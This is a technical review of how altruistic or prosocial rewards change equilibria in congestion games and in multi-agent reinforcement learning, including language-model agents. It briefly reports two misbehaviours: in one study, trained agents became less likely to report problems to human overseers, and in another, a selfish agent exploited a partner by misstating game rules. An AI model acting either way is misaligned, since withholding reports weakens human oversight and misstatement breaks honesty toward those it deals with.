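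If all the drivers are selfish, half go through A and half through B without using the link. Each trip takes 20 minutes, for a total of 40,000 car-minutes. If half of the drivers are altruists, they can settle on the bypass, where each spends 30 minutes, because a trip through A or B would also add 30 minutes to the group's total once the delay to others is included. With the altruists gone, the selfish drivers switch to the link, so each of them uses both of the roads that slow down with traffic. Their trips still take 20 minutes, so the total rises to 50,000. If all the drivers were altruists, it would return to 40,000.

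The original pattern is still an equilibrium in this mixed population. If the two 10-minute roads take 11.25 minutes instead, only the bad pattern is an equilibrium, and the total rises from 45,000 to 50,000.

A banned turn can have the same effect as the link. Hill and Brown consider a network with two roads to a midpoint, two roads onward, and a bypass. The network is series-parallel, but forbidding one combination of roads leaves the same choices as in the previous example, and altruists again raise the total by a quarter.

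Brown and Marden proved that any formula that sets each road's toll using only that road's delay function, and that improves the price of anarchy over all networks, must increase congestion on at least one network when some drivers nearly ignore tolls. A prosocial reward that only part of the traffic receives has the same structure. Improving outcomes without this risk therefore requires some knowledge of the network as a whole.

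### When each agent is large

Fewer guarantees are available when one agent can noticeably change the delay on a resource. For linear congestion games with unequal altruism weights, Chen and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy is at most

(5 + 2α_max + 2α_min)/(2 − α_max + 2α_min)

where α_max and α_min are the highest and lowest weights. With equal weights, this becomes the earlier bound of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). With a mixture of selfish and fully altruistic agents, it is 7. Chen and colleagues showed that the formula is exact only for equal weights, and Bilò's later limit of 17/3 also applies to this mixture, so 7 overstates the worst case.

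The formula is loose because the proof multiplies the harm on the resources that agents join by α_max, and the relief on those they leave by α_min. For a mixture of weights 0 and 1, it counts all of the harm and none of the relief, although no single agent weighs them that way. The bound also doesn't depend on how many agents have each weight, so it is the same for one altruist among a thousand agents as for an even split, and it can't help a developer decide whether to expand a rollout from 10% to 50%.

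Chen and colleagues obtained a more encouraging bound for games in which each agent picks one resource from a common list, delays are linear and nobody randomises. If a share f of the agents is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

(4 − 2f)/(3 − f)

The worst-case bound falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the agents are altruists, and to 1 when all of them are. The proof separates the resources that have at least one altruistic user from the rest. A resource with an altruist on it has no more users than it would have in some optimal state, because otherwise the altruist would move. Only the remaining resources can be overloaded, and they account for a smaller part of the total cost as the proportion of altruists grows. When half the agents are altruists, that part is at most two thirds.

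### Games without roads

*Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) extends the index to large populations in which everyone chooses between cooperating and defecting. It measures welfare instead of cost, so an index below 1 means harm. The paper proves that altruists can do harm only if welfare is convex in the share of cooperators, meaning each additional cooperator adds more to welfare than the previous one did.

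In one of their examples, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. Selfish agents all defect, so their average welfare is 20. If u is the share of cooperators, average welfare is 18u² − 17u + 20, which reaches its minimum of about 16 when 47% cooperate. The curve is flat at that point, so no altruist can raise welfare by switching alone. A population with at least 47% altruists can therefore be in equilibrium at this minimum, with welfare 20% below the selfish level. Unlike in the road networks, this harm is possible even when everyone is altruistic.

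This is weaker evidence of danger than the road examples without ties. If the share of cooperators moved slightly away from 47% in either direction, altruists would have a reason to move it further.

Hill and colleagues' index also divides the worst equilibrium with some altruists by the best equilibrium with only selfish agents. In Brown's networks, all selfish equilibria have the same total delay, so the baseline is clear. In a game with several selfish equilibria, such as a stag hunt, the index can indicate harm even if the altruists change nothing.

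### Testing a particular network

Yi and Wei studied how fully altruistic cars affect a fixed network when the delay on each road is a constant plus a term that grows with a power of the load. If the power is the same on every road and all routes take equally long when empty, altruists have no effect, because they rank the routes as selfish drivers do. Altruists also do no harm if no route ends up with more human drivers than it had before. In the three-road example, that condition fails on the main road.

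For linear delays, Yi and Wei give a test for whether the first few altruists cause harm. It applies when these altruists would all choose the same route and human drivers don't use that route. The test compares the extra time the altruists spend with the time everyone else saves after the human drivers have adjusted their routes.

In their example, a direct road takes 18.3 units of time when empty, while the routes in use take about 13.9. An altruist that moves to the direct road would lower total delay if nobody else reacted. But after the human drivers adjust, each of the first altruists loses about 4.41 units and saves the others about 4.38 units in total. Total delay rises until the altruistic share reaches about 5%, though with these parameters the increase is less than 0.1%. If the direct road instead takes 11 units when empty and slows down more with traffic, total delay falls overall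 as the altruistic share grows.

Central control of the fleet doesn't necessarily prevent harm. Yi and Wei proved that, with convex delays, a controller that minimises total delay while treating the human drivers' routes as fixed has the same equilibria as altruistic cars that each choose their own route. A controller that commits to its routes before the human drivers choose theirs can do better. In the first three-road example, it could keep all 500 fleet cars on the main road. Human drivers would then have no reason to leave the side road, and the total would stay at 10,000 car-minutes.

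## What did the reinforcement-learning studies test and find?

The early reinforcement-learning studies of prosocial rewards, from 2017 to 2020, used small neural networks in simple games. Researchers have since repeated parts of this work with language models.

### Stag hunts with two and five agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested the basic two-agent stag hunt. They varied the loss from hunting alone and gave a prosocial reward with α = 1 to both agents, one agent or neither. The agents learned by policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when it brings a higher reward. Each run lasted 400 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 50 rounds of 300 runs.

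Pairs of selfish agents did badly, especially when the penalty for hunting alone was high. The prosocial reward made joint hunting more common but didn't guarantee it. Making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, because a selfish partner that keeps meeting a hunter learns that hunting is rewarded. A developer who controls only one agent, and cares only about that agent's payoff, can therefore still do better by making it prosocial.

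The results were less consistent with five agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed them on a network, where each agent chose one action per round and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group learned to hunt. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little influence, and even several did not reliably help.

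The payoffs may explain why. Suppose hunting alone yields −2. An outer agent in the star has only one partner, so it should hunt if the central agent does. In the fully connected network, hunting yields as much as foraging only when three of an agent's four partners hunt, and a single prosocial agent is only one of those three.

The clearest failure came in the weak-link game. Five agents each choose an effort level from 0 to 5, and each receives A × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort), where A is a multiplier the experimenters varied. Everyone does best if all five choose 5. Over 100 runs, the agents coordinated poorly on that outcome even when all were prosocial and A was high.

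These agents had an altruism weight α of only 1/6, but a higher weight would not have removed the basic problem. If everyone chooses an effort of 2 and one agent raises its own to 3, the lowest effort is still 2. The extra effort lowers that agent's own payoff and benefits nobody, so no altruism weight makes it worthwhile. Random starting policies make this worse. If five agents pick among the six effort levels at random, at least one of them picks zero in about 60% of rounds, and the others then get nothing for their effort.

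### Grid games and Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of agents in four games where cooperation requires a sequence of moves. Three of the games use a 5 × 5 grid.

- In the **Markov stag hunt**, a plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it. A stag gives 5 points to each agent if both reach it together, but an agent that meets it alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
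- In **Harvest**, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents.
- In **Escalation**, the agents earn 1 point each whenever they step together onto a marked square. If one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.
- **Escalation Pong** applies the same idea to the Atari game. Both agents earn a point for every hit, and an agent that misses the ball causes its partner a loss proportional to the number of hits so far.

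The agents learned from screen images and trained for 200,000 episodes in the first two games, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 in Pong. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared one agent's payoff when neither, one or both agents were prosocial. They plotted averages with standard errors but did not state the number of runs for these games.

Prosocial rewards generally raised payoffs, with the weakest effect in the Markov stag hunt and in Harvest at very high risk. The two Escalation games suit a prosocial reward particularly well because the penalty for breaking a streak falls entirely on the partner. A selfish agent has no direct reason to avoid causing that loss, whereas an agent with α = 1 counts it in full.

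One prosocial agent was enough to help in Harvest but made little difference in the Markov stag hunt. Agents that move at random in Harvest often pick mature plants by accident, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In the Markov stag hunt, the agent the stag is chasing is likely to run into it while its partner is elsewhere, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. When both agents are prosocial, each has a reason to join the hunt, because doing so spares its partner the loss.

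In another version, the stag ran away, and the agents never learned to hunt it. Two agents exploring at random rarely reached it at the same moment, so the prosocial reward had few successful hunts to reinforce.

Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of three problems with using prosocial rewards elsewhere. In a social dilemma, where each agent can gain at the others' expense, a selfish partner may exploit a prosocial agent. A partner that doesn't adapt will not learn to hunt, so the prosocial agent takes the risk of hunting without any benefit. Prosocial rewards can also be noisier, which tends to slow learning. If ten agents' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, their sum has ten times the variance of one agent's reward, although each agent may have little effect on the other nine.

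### Guilt and envy in social dilemmas

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studies two games that, unlike stag hunts, give each agent a short-term reason not to cooperate whatever the others do. In both, five agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and an agent can give up 1 point to make another lose 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, which is unrelated to the two-agent game of the same name, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby and never regrow where agents have stripped an area bare.

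Hughes and colleagues subtracted two penalties from each agent's reward. One, which they compare to guilt, grows with how far the agent is ahead of the others, and the other, which they compare to envy, grows with how far it is behind. Neither corresponds to a fixed altruism weight α. Only the guilt penalty is a prosocial reward, because it makes an agent that is ahead of everyone benefit when others earn more, as a positive α would. The envy penalty makes an agent that is behind everyone lose when others earn more, as a negative α would.

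The agents learned by an actor-critic method, a form of policy gradient in which the agent also learns to predict its future reward. Selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game. The two penalties helped in different places:

| | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large gain when all five agents have it; two of them regularly clean | No gain in cooperation |
| Harvest | Small gain when all five agents have it | Larger gain, even when only one agent has it |

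The envy penalty, which is not prosocial, thus produced the best result in Harvest. An envious agent fined those that took too many apples, and they learned to hold back. However, the group lost a large share of its gains to fines. Guilt involved no such losses in Cleanup, but it needed a group of mostly guilty agents. Hughes and colleagues describe guilty agents as quite exploitable.

A simplified model in the same paper shows why numbers matter. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d. If a share x of a large group cooperates, the average reward is d − (d − c)x, so a defector is ahead of the average by (d − c)x. With a guilt weight of w, the defector's reward after the penalty is

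d − w(d − c)x

This falls below c when wx is greater than 1. With a weight of 2, defecting is better for an agent until half the group cooperates, after which cooperating is better.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, most of the benefit disappeared. They concluded that the penalties work partly by giving agents early feedback. An agent that strips an orchard would otherwise experience the harm only much later, when it is hard to connect to the action that caused it.

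### Populations with different preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents should all have the same social preference. They used Cleanup and a variant of Harvest called HarvestPatch, in which the apples grow in separate patches. Each population had 30 agents, and five of them played together in each 1,000-step episode, so an agent's partners varied.

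Their reward is based on social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how someone wants to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express it as an angle: at 0° an agent wants everything for itself, at 45° it wants the others' average reward to equal its own, and at 90° it wants the others to have everything. The agent loses reward in proportion to the gap between its target angle and the angle of the actual division. The angle doesn't convert to α because it describes a preferred ratio, not how much the agent values an additional point for someone else.

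McKee and colleagues trained four uniform populations at each of three angles in each game. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, with average angles from 15° to 75°. The table gives the mean collective return and equality score for some of these groups. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
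|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A preference for equal division had almost no effect in Cleanup, perhaps because a 45° agent is already satisfied when everyone earns equally little. The pure altruists earned far more in total, but unequally. Most did work that helped the group, while a few specialised in collecting apples. McKee and colleagues treat this as a form of the lazy agent problem, in which some agents stop learning the task itself and rely on the shared part of the reward. They note that a high collective return can hide this problem.

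The median return per agent was higher in the mixed populations, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the success of the mixed populations at 75° could reflect their average preference as well as their diversity. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the mixed populations' return was only slightly higher. In HarvestPatch the difference was 98, well below the standard deviation of 236 among the mixed populations.

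### When a fully shared reward does worse

Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found two shared tasks in which giving each agent only the team's reward was not the best choice.

In the first task, four predators chase one prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around, catching it by surrounding it on all four sides. In the second task, four agents each play a note, and the team earns reward for valid chords and loses reward for repetition. Only 48 of the 20,736 combinations of notes are valid chords. Each agent's training reward was a weighted average of the team's reward and an individual reward for acting in a preferred way.

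Durugkar and colleagues tested 23 combinations of preferences with many different weightings, averaging eight or nine runs for each. In both tasks, some partial weightings did better than the fully shared reward. They then searched for the best weights. After 34 trials in the predator task, the best setting weighted the team's reward at only 0.09 to 0.35. The predators caught the prey in about 18 steps, less than half the time taken under the strongest baseline. In the chord task, 29 trials found a setting with weights from 0.49 to 0.98 that scored more than three times as high as the fully shared reward.

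However, these experiments don't show that selfishness helps a team. The individual reward was for following a policy the agent had already learned to imitate, whereas in a stag hunt or Cleanup it is the agent's own payoff. Three of the four preferred policies in the predator task could catch the prey, so the individual reward gave frequent guidance, while the team's reward arrived only at the end of an episode. Durugkar and colleagues checked that the benefit did not come merely from a narrower search, and partial weightings helped even when one preference was for random actions. But the best result from dozens of trials probably overstates what the same weights would achieve on average.

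They also worked out how much weight the team's reward needs for the best joint action to remain an equilibrium. If an agent could gain 1 unit of individual reward by abandoning that action, and the team would lose 3 units, the team's reward needs a weight above 1/4. An individual reward that conflicts with the task can therefore be harmless if its weight is small enough.

A study of a language-model team produced evidence in the other direction. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each analyse one region of a medical image and another agent writes the report. The researchers compared a shared reward for report quality with an individual reward based on how much worse the report would be without each regional agent's contribution. The individual reward gave slightly worse clinical results. The researchers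 conclude that estimates of individual credit were too noisy to be useful in such a short task.

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used a fully shared reward on a much larger scale in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to act as an organisation of up to nine agents, in which a chief executive hires specialists and the agents coordinate on a message board. Every action by every agent received the same credit for the team's result. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. This result narrows the claim by Hughes and colleagues that optimising a group's reward is ineffective because of the lazy agent problem. Shared credit can be enough when the agents have a common task and start from a capable model.

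Only part of the improvement over a single agent came from teamwork. When one agent could use as many tokens as the whole organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain, but took about three times as long. The training did not produce general prosocial behaviour. In separate tests of collective action, Zarov and colleagues found that cooperation did not improve uniformly and depended on incentives and enforcement. The agents still refused harmful actions almost always, but in two of three scenarios they became less likely to report problems to human overseers. Zarov and colleagues suggest this was because the training did not reward such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

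### Language models in social dilemmas

A language model could behave differently from a small network in a social dilemma, because it has already learned human norms of cooperation from text. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those norms survive training on selfish rewards. The researchers trained models from several families in three two-player games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its name and usual labels removed. Models from every family ended up playing greedily in every game, even when they started out more cooperative.

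The most informative game for prosocial rewards is Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each agent has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1, so they need to exchange messages to find out who should get the coins. Both then request a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

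If both agents always ask for all ten coins, each gets five and earns 50 or 5 depending on its hand, an average of 27.5. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent that values them more, the average is 50. Piche and colleagues trained agents on their own reward, on the sum of both agents' rewards (α = 1), or with a method called Advantage Alignment. They ran each method eight times with a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged the results over 256 games per run.

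| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Prosocial with prosocial | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Prosocial with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

These results support both the optimistic and the cautionary conclusions of the earlier studies. Prosocial agents earned almost the maximum reward when they played each other, but a selfish agent paired with a prosocial one earned nearly three times as much as its partner. The mixed pair still earned more in total than two selfish agents, 68.1 compared with 55. Replacing one selfish agent with a prosocial one therefore increased total reward, but the developer of the prosocial agent would see its own reward fall from 27.5 to 17.5.

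Advantage Alignment instead reinforces actions that help the partner during training if recent play has gone well for the agent, and discourages them if it has gone badly. These agents cooperate with cooperators and stop cooperating when a partner becomes greedy. They lost little to selfish agents, but earned less with each other than the prosocial agents did. Their average of 41.6 includes two runs, out of eight, that ended in greedy play.

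Piche and colleagues also trained a selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model set to a low level of reasoning and not trained further. Over three runs, the selfish agent learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by misstating which hand beat which. A model may therefore be exploitable even without a prosocial reward. However, a selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate.

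### Better equilibria or different ones

Prosocial rewards can improve results by helping agents reach a good equilibrium that already exists, or by changing which states are equilibria. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes games in which an agent gains by defecting while others cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, from games in which it does not, such as the stag hunt. This distinction helps separate the two effects.

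In the two-agent stag hunt, the prosocial reward helped by making learners more likely to reach joint hunting, the better of two existing equilibria. Joint foraging remains an equilibrium even at α = 1, because an agent that hunts alone lowers its own reward and leaves its partner's unchanged. The weak-link game also has several equilibria, but there the prosocial reward did not lead learners to the best one.

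Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a prosocial reward can also remove the bad equilibrium in some stag hunts where the safe action earns a higher reward against a cooperator than against another agent playing safe. Their Harvest game resembles this case. Suppose two agents that both rush for young plants get half of them each, averaging half a point per plant. If only one rushes, it gets 1 point per plant and the other gets nothing. The total is 1 either way, so an agent with α = 1 has no reason to rush even if its partner does.

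In Trust-and-Split, a social dilemma, a small altruism weight α can change the equilibria. In a single round with known hands, a selfish agent does best by asking for everything. If the agent with the losing hand gives up its claim, it loses 5 and its partner gains 50, so any α above 0.1 makes conceding worthwhile, and mutual greed is no longer an equilibrium of that round. In a repeated game, selfish agents can also sustain cooperation by punishing greed, as the Advantage Alignment agents did.

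In the simplified model of Hughes and colleagues, guilt makes cooperation stable once enough agents cooperate, but universal defection also remains stable. In effect, guilt turns a social dilemma into a stag hunt, so the agents still have to reach the better of two equilibria. In the tasks with a common team reward, the best joint action was already an equilibrium, and the choice of reward affected how well the agents learned to find it.

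The choice of games also favours prosocial rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer chose games with a good equilibrium that selfish learners often miss. Hughes and colleagues forced some agents to cooperate or defect in Cleanup and Harvest, and confirmed that selfish behaviour benefited the individual and harmed the group. McKee and colleagues used versions of the same two games, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also uses two games of this type. Researchers choose such games because they want to solve the problem of selfish agents failing to cooperate. None of these studies set out to test a game like the one with three agents and six resources, where selfish agents would leave a wasteful state and fully altruistic agents would stay in it.

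## How can both findings hold in the same game?

Altruism can create a bad equilibrium in a game and still make good outcomes more common, because the equilibrium agents usually reach may not be the worst one. One way to see this is to find a quantity that falls whenever an agent improves its position, then compare the state where that quantity is lowest with the worst equilibrium. Another is to count the starting points that lead to each equilibrium.

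### A quantity that every improvement lowers

A potential function assigns each joint state a number that changes by exactly as much as an agent's perceived cost when that agent alone changes its action. Robert Rosenthal found one for selfish congestion games in 1973. His function, Φ, is a sum over all resources, in which a resource with x users and delay d(x) contributes d(1) + d(2) + … + d(x). An agent that joins the resource adds d(x + 1), the delay it will face there, and an agent that leaves removes d(x), the delay it faced before. In a cost-sharing game, a resource of cost c with x users contributes c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/x) instead.

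Agents who share the same altruism weight have a potential function too. Chen and colleagues write perceived cost as (1 − α) × own cost + α × C, where C is the social cost. When one agent moves, its own cost changes by as much as Φ does, so its perceived cost changes by as much as

Φ_α = (1 − α)Φ + αC

Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, had already used this function for congestion games with any delays.

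A state is an equilibrium if no single move lowers Φ_α. The state with the lowest Φ_α, called the minimiser, is therefore always an equilibrium, but other equilibria can have a higher Φ_α. At α = 1, Φ_α is the social cost, so the minimiser is the optimum.

In the six-resource game built for α = 1, altruism adds an equilibrium without moving the lowest point. Both quantities depend only on how many of the three agents take their long options.

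| Agents on long options | Φ, which guides selfish agents | C, which guides fully altruistic agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 16 | 21 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 |

Starting from the state in the last row, selfish agents can improve one at a time until they reach the optimum, while fully altruistic agents may never leave that state. Yet the optimum has the lowest value in both columns, and the gap between it and the other states is larger in the second.

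The formula for Φ_α works only when all agents have equal weights. Hoefer and Skopalik describe three selfish agents and one full altruist who choose between two identical resources, where the delay is 4 for one user, 8 for two and 9 for three. With two agents on each resource, the total delay is 32. The altruist then moves, because a three-to-one split lowers the total to 31. A selfish agent on the crowded resource then switches to the other, which cuts its own delay from 9 to 8 and restores the even split, so the altruist moves again. This game has no equilibrium unless agents randomise, so it can't have a potential function. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that a potential exists for any mixture of weights when delays are linear.

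### What the lowest point costs

The potential gives a bound because it is never far from the social cost. As before, it is enough to consider linear congestion games in which each resource's delay equals its number of users. A resource with x users then adds x² to C and 1 + 2 + … + x = x(x + 1)/2 to Φ. Its contribution to Φ_α is

(1 − α) × (x² + x)/2 + αx² = (1 + α)/2 × x² + (1 − α)/2 × x

For whole numbers, x lies between 0 and x². Replacing the last x by 0 gives a lower limit, and replacing it by x² gives an upper one. Summed over resources, these limits are

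(1 + α)/2 × C ≤ Φ_α ≤ C

Now let s be the minimiser and s* the optimum. Since Φ_α is at least as low at s as at s*,

(1 + α)/2 × C(s) ≤ Φ_α(s) ≤ Φ_α(s*) ≤ C(s*)

Dividing by (1 + α)/2 shows that the minimiser costs at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum.

Cost-sharing games work the same way. A resource in use adds c to C, and between c and c × H_n to Φ, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and n is the number of agents. Therefore

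C ≤ Φ_α ≤ [(1 − α)H_n + α] × C

and the minimiser costs at most (1 − α)H_n + α times the optimum. Both bounds are also bounds on the price of stability, since the best equilibrium can't cost more than the minimiser.

Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, lowered the congestion bound to (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α) by combining the inequality Φ_α(s) ≤ Φ_α(s*) with the condition that no agent gains by moving alone. They also constructed games with a single equilibrium whose cost relative to the optimum comes arbitrarily close to this bound, so it cannot be lowered further.

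| Cost relative to the optimum | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion, simple bound for the minimiser | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Linear congestion, exact bound for the minimiser | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Cost sharing with ten agents, worst equilibrium | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Cost sharing with ten agents, bound for the minimiser | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |

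In both classes of game, increasing altruism weakens the guarantee for the worst equilibrium but strengthens the guarantee for the minimiser.

Mild spite has the opposite effect. In Kleer and Schäfer's model, the price of anarchy of linear congestion games is lowest, at about 2.155, when agents count only 0.625 of the load that others cause. This corresponds to α = −0.375, so each agent slightly prefers others to be delayed. But the price of stability rises to about 2.01, from 1.58 for selfish agents.

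Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, proved that this conflict is general. They studied tolls that each depend only on the delay function of the tolled resource. When delays are convex and never fall with load, the tolls with the lowest possible price of anarchy have a price of stability that is just as high. For linear delays, both are about 2.012. Only Pigou's toll, which gives selfish agents the same incentives as α = 1, guarantees a price of stability of 1. It has the lowest possible price of anarchy only when delays are constant.

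A designer who expects agents to find the minimiser would therefore choose α = 1, but one who wants the best worst-case guarantee would not. Chandan and colleagues also found that this conflict doesn't depend on the worst values coming from different games. Under either of these two rules, a single game can have both the high and the low ratio, as the six-resource game does at α = 1.

Some classes of game avoid the conflict. Kleer and Schäfer proved that if every equilibrium in a class of linear congestion games is optimal at α = 1, that class's price of anarchy never rises as α goes from 0 to 1.

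### Noisy learners and the minimiser

The bounds for the minimiser would matter little if agents had no tendency to reach it. One simple model of learning, known as logit dynamics, gives them that tendency. At each step, one agent chosen at random reconsiders its action. It picks each available action with a probability proportional to

e^(−perceived cost/T)

where T is the noise level. With a high T the agent chooses almost at random, and with a low T it nearly always takes the action with the lowest perceived cost.

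In a game with a potential function, the long-run share of time that the agents spend in a state is proportional to e^(−Φ_α/T), wherever they started. As T shrinks, they spend almost all their time in the state with the lowest potential, or in several states if they tie. Because agents sometimes make a move that raises their cost, they can leave an equilibrium that would trap agents who never make such moves.

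*Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2010) applies the model to selfish agents in the version of the six-resource game where every delay equals the number of users. The total delay is 6 at the optimum and 15 at the other equilibrium, the full 2.5 times as much. When agents choose entirely at random, the paper's formula gives an average total delay of 13.5, already below 15. At T = 1, the agents spend about 94% of the time at the optimum, and the average total delay is about 6.45.

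They also get there quickly. Whatever the others are doing, an agent that reconsiders picks its short option with a probability of at least one half, so the time needed has a fixed upper limit at any noise level. The same reasoning applies to fully altruistic agents in the version built for α = 1, because moving to a short option never raises C. These agents have an equilibrium at three times the optimum but would rarely be in it. But the speed depends on the tie between the last two rows of the table. In the version where slightly lower delays on the H resources break the tie, agents with very little noise would stay in the bad state for a long time.

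The stag hunt shows how long such a wait can be. With payoffs of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −2 for hunting alone, compare how much an agent loses by abandoning each equilibrium:

- An agent that stops hunting while its partner continues loses 1 if it is selfish. At α = 1 it loses 5, because the pair's total falls from 4 to −1.
- An agent that starts hunting while its partner forages loses 3 if it is selfish. It also loses 3 at α = 1, as the total falls from 2 to −1.

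In a two-agent game like this, the equilibrium with the larger loss is the minimiser. For an altruism weight of α, the loss is 1 + 4α for hunting and 3 for foraging. Selfish agents therefore favour foraging, fully altruistic agents favour hunting, and the preference switches at α = 0.5.

With T = 0.25, fully altruistic agents are in the long run about 3,000 times as likely to be hunting together as foraging together. But if they begin by foraging, it takes about 163,000 steps on average before either hunts. Altruism doesn't shorten this wait, because the loss from hunting alone is 3 at every weight.

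*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) proves that, in games with a potential function, the waiting time grows at most roughly in proportion to e^(R/T), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest potential. Some games come close to this limit. The paper also proves that the waiting time stays bounded as noise falls if every agent has an action that is best whatever the others do. Lower noise therefore makes agents spend more of their time at the minimiser in the long run, but they can take longer than any realistic training time to reach that long-run behaviour.

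In *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015), the potential minimisers define the outcome only if agents also revise one at a time. When several agents may revise at once, the paper proves that the favoured states include at least one equilibrium, which is a much weaker guarantee. The agents in most reinforcement-learning studies all learn at the same time, so the logit result is a reason to expect them to favour the minimiser, but it doesn't prove that they will.

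### Where learners start

Training usually ends long before the starting point ceases to matter, which makes basins of attraction the more direct explanation of the experimental results. In the belief-based model that Peysakhovich and Lerer use, the selfish agents in this stag hunt need a belief p above 0.75 before they hunt. A fully altruistic agent compares the pair's expected totals:

- Hunting gives 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1.
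- Foraging gives −p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 3p.

Hunting is better when 8p is above 3, so the threshold falls to 0.375. An agent can now tolerate more doubt and still prefer to hunt, but nothing else has changed. The worst equilibrium, foraging together, is no better than before. At α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and the logit agents switch from favouring foraging to hunting.

Peysakhovich and Lerer derive the threshold for any two-agent stag hunt. Let h be the payoff for hunting together and m the payoff for foraging together. When only one agent hunts, let g be the hunter's payoff and c the forager's. Finally, let w = α/(1 + α), which is what they call the level of prosociality. Then the threshold is

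p* = [(m − g) − w(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

Their theorem assumes that h > c ≥ m > g, which makes m − g, c − g and the denominator positive. The threshold therefore falls as either agent becomes more altruistic. Once w reaches (m − g)/(c − g), hunting is at least as good as foraging whatever an agent believes its partner will do. In the example above that ratio is 1, so an agent would hunt regardless of what it expected its partner to do only if it ignored its own payoff completely.

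The sign of c − g determines whether altruism makes an agent more or less willing to try the better option. If the two agents fail to coordinate in a stag hunt, the one that tried the better option does badly and its partner does fine, so c is greater than g. An altruistic agent also values its partner's payoff, which offsets part of its own loss, so it accepts the risk more readily.

In a cost-sharing game, the agent that tries the better option leaves its partner to pay for the other one. Suppose two agents choose between resources that cost 1 and 9, and let q be the probability that an agent gives its partner of choosing the cheap one. A selfish agent expects to pay 1 − 0.5q on the cheap resource and 4.5 + 4.5q on the expensive one, so it always takes the cheap one. A fully altruistic agent compares the expected totals instead:

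- Choosing the cheap resource gives q × 1 + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 9q.
- Choosing the expensive one gives q × 10 + (1 − q) × 9 = 9 + q.

The cheap resource is better only when q is above 0.1. Below that, both agents choose the expensive one, observe each other doing so and become more certain that they should.

The threshold formula gives the same answer if choosing the cheap resource takes the place of hunting. The payoffs are then h = −0.5, m = −4.5, g = −1 and c = −9, so the theorem's conditions fail and c − g is −8. The threshold becomes p* = (8w − 3.5)/5, which rises with altruism, so altruism shrinks the basin of the good equilibrium in this game. The threshold is negative for selfish agents, who choose the cheap resource whatever they expect their partner to do. It reaches zero at α = 7/9 and 0.1 at α = 1.

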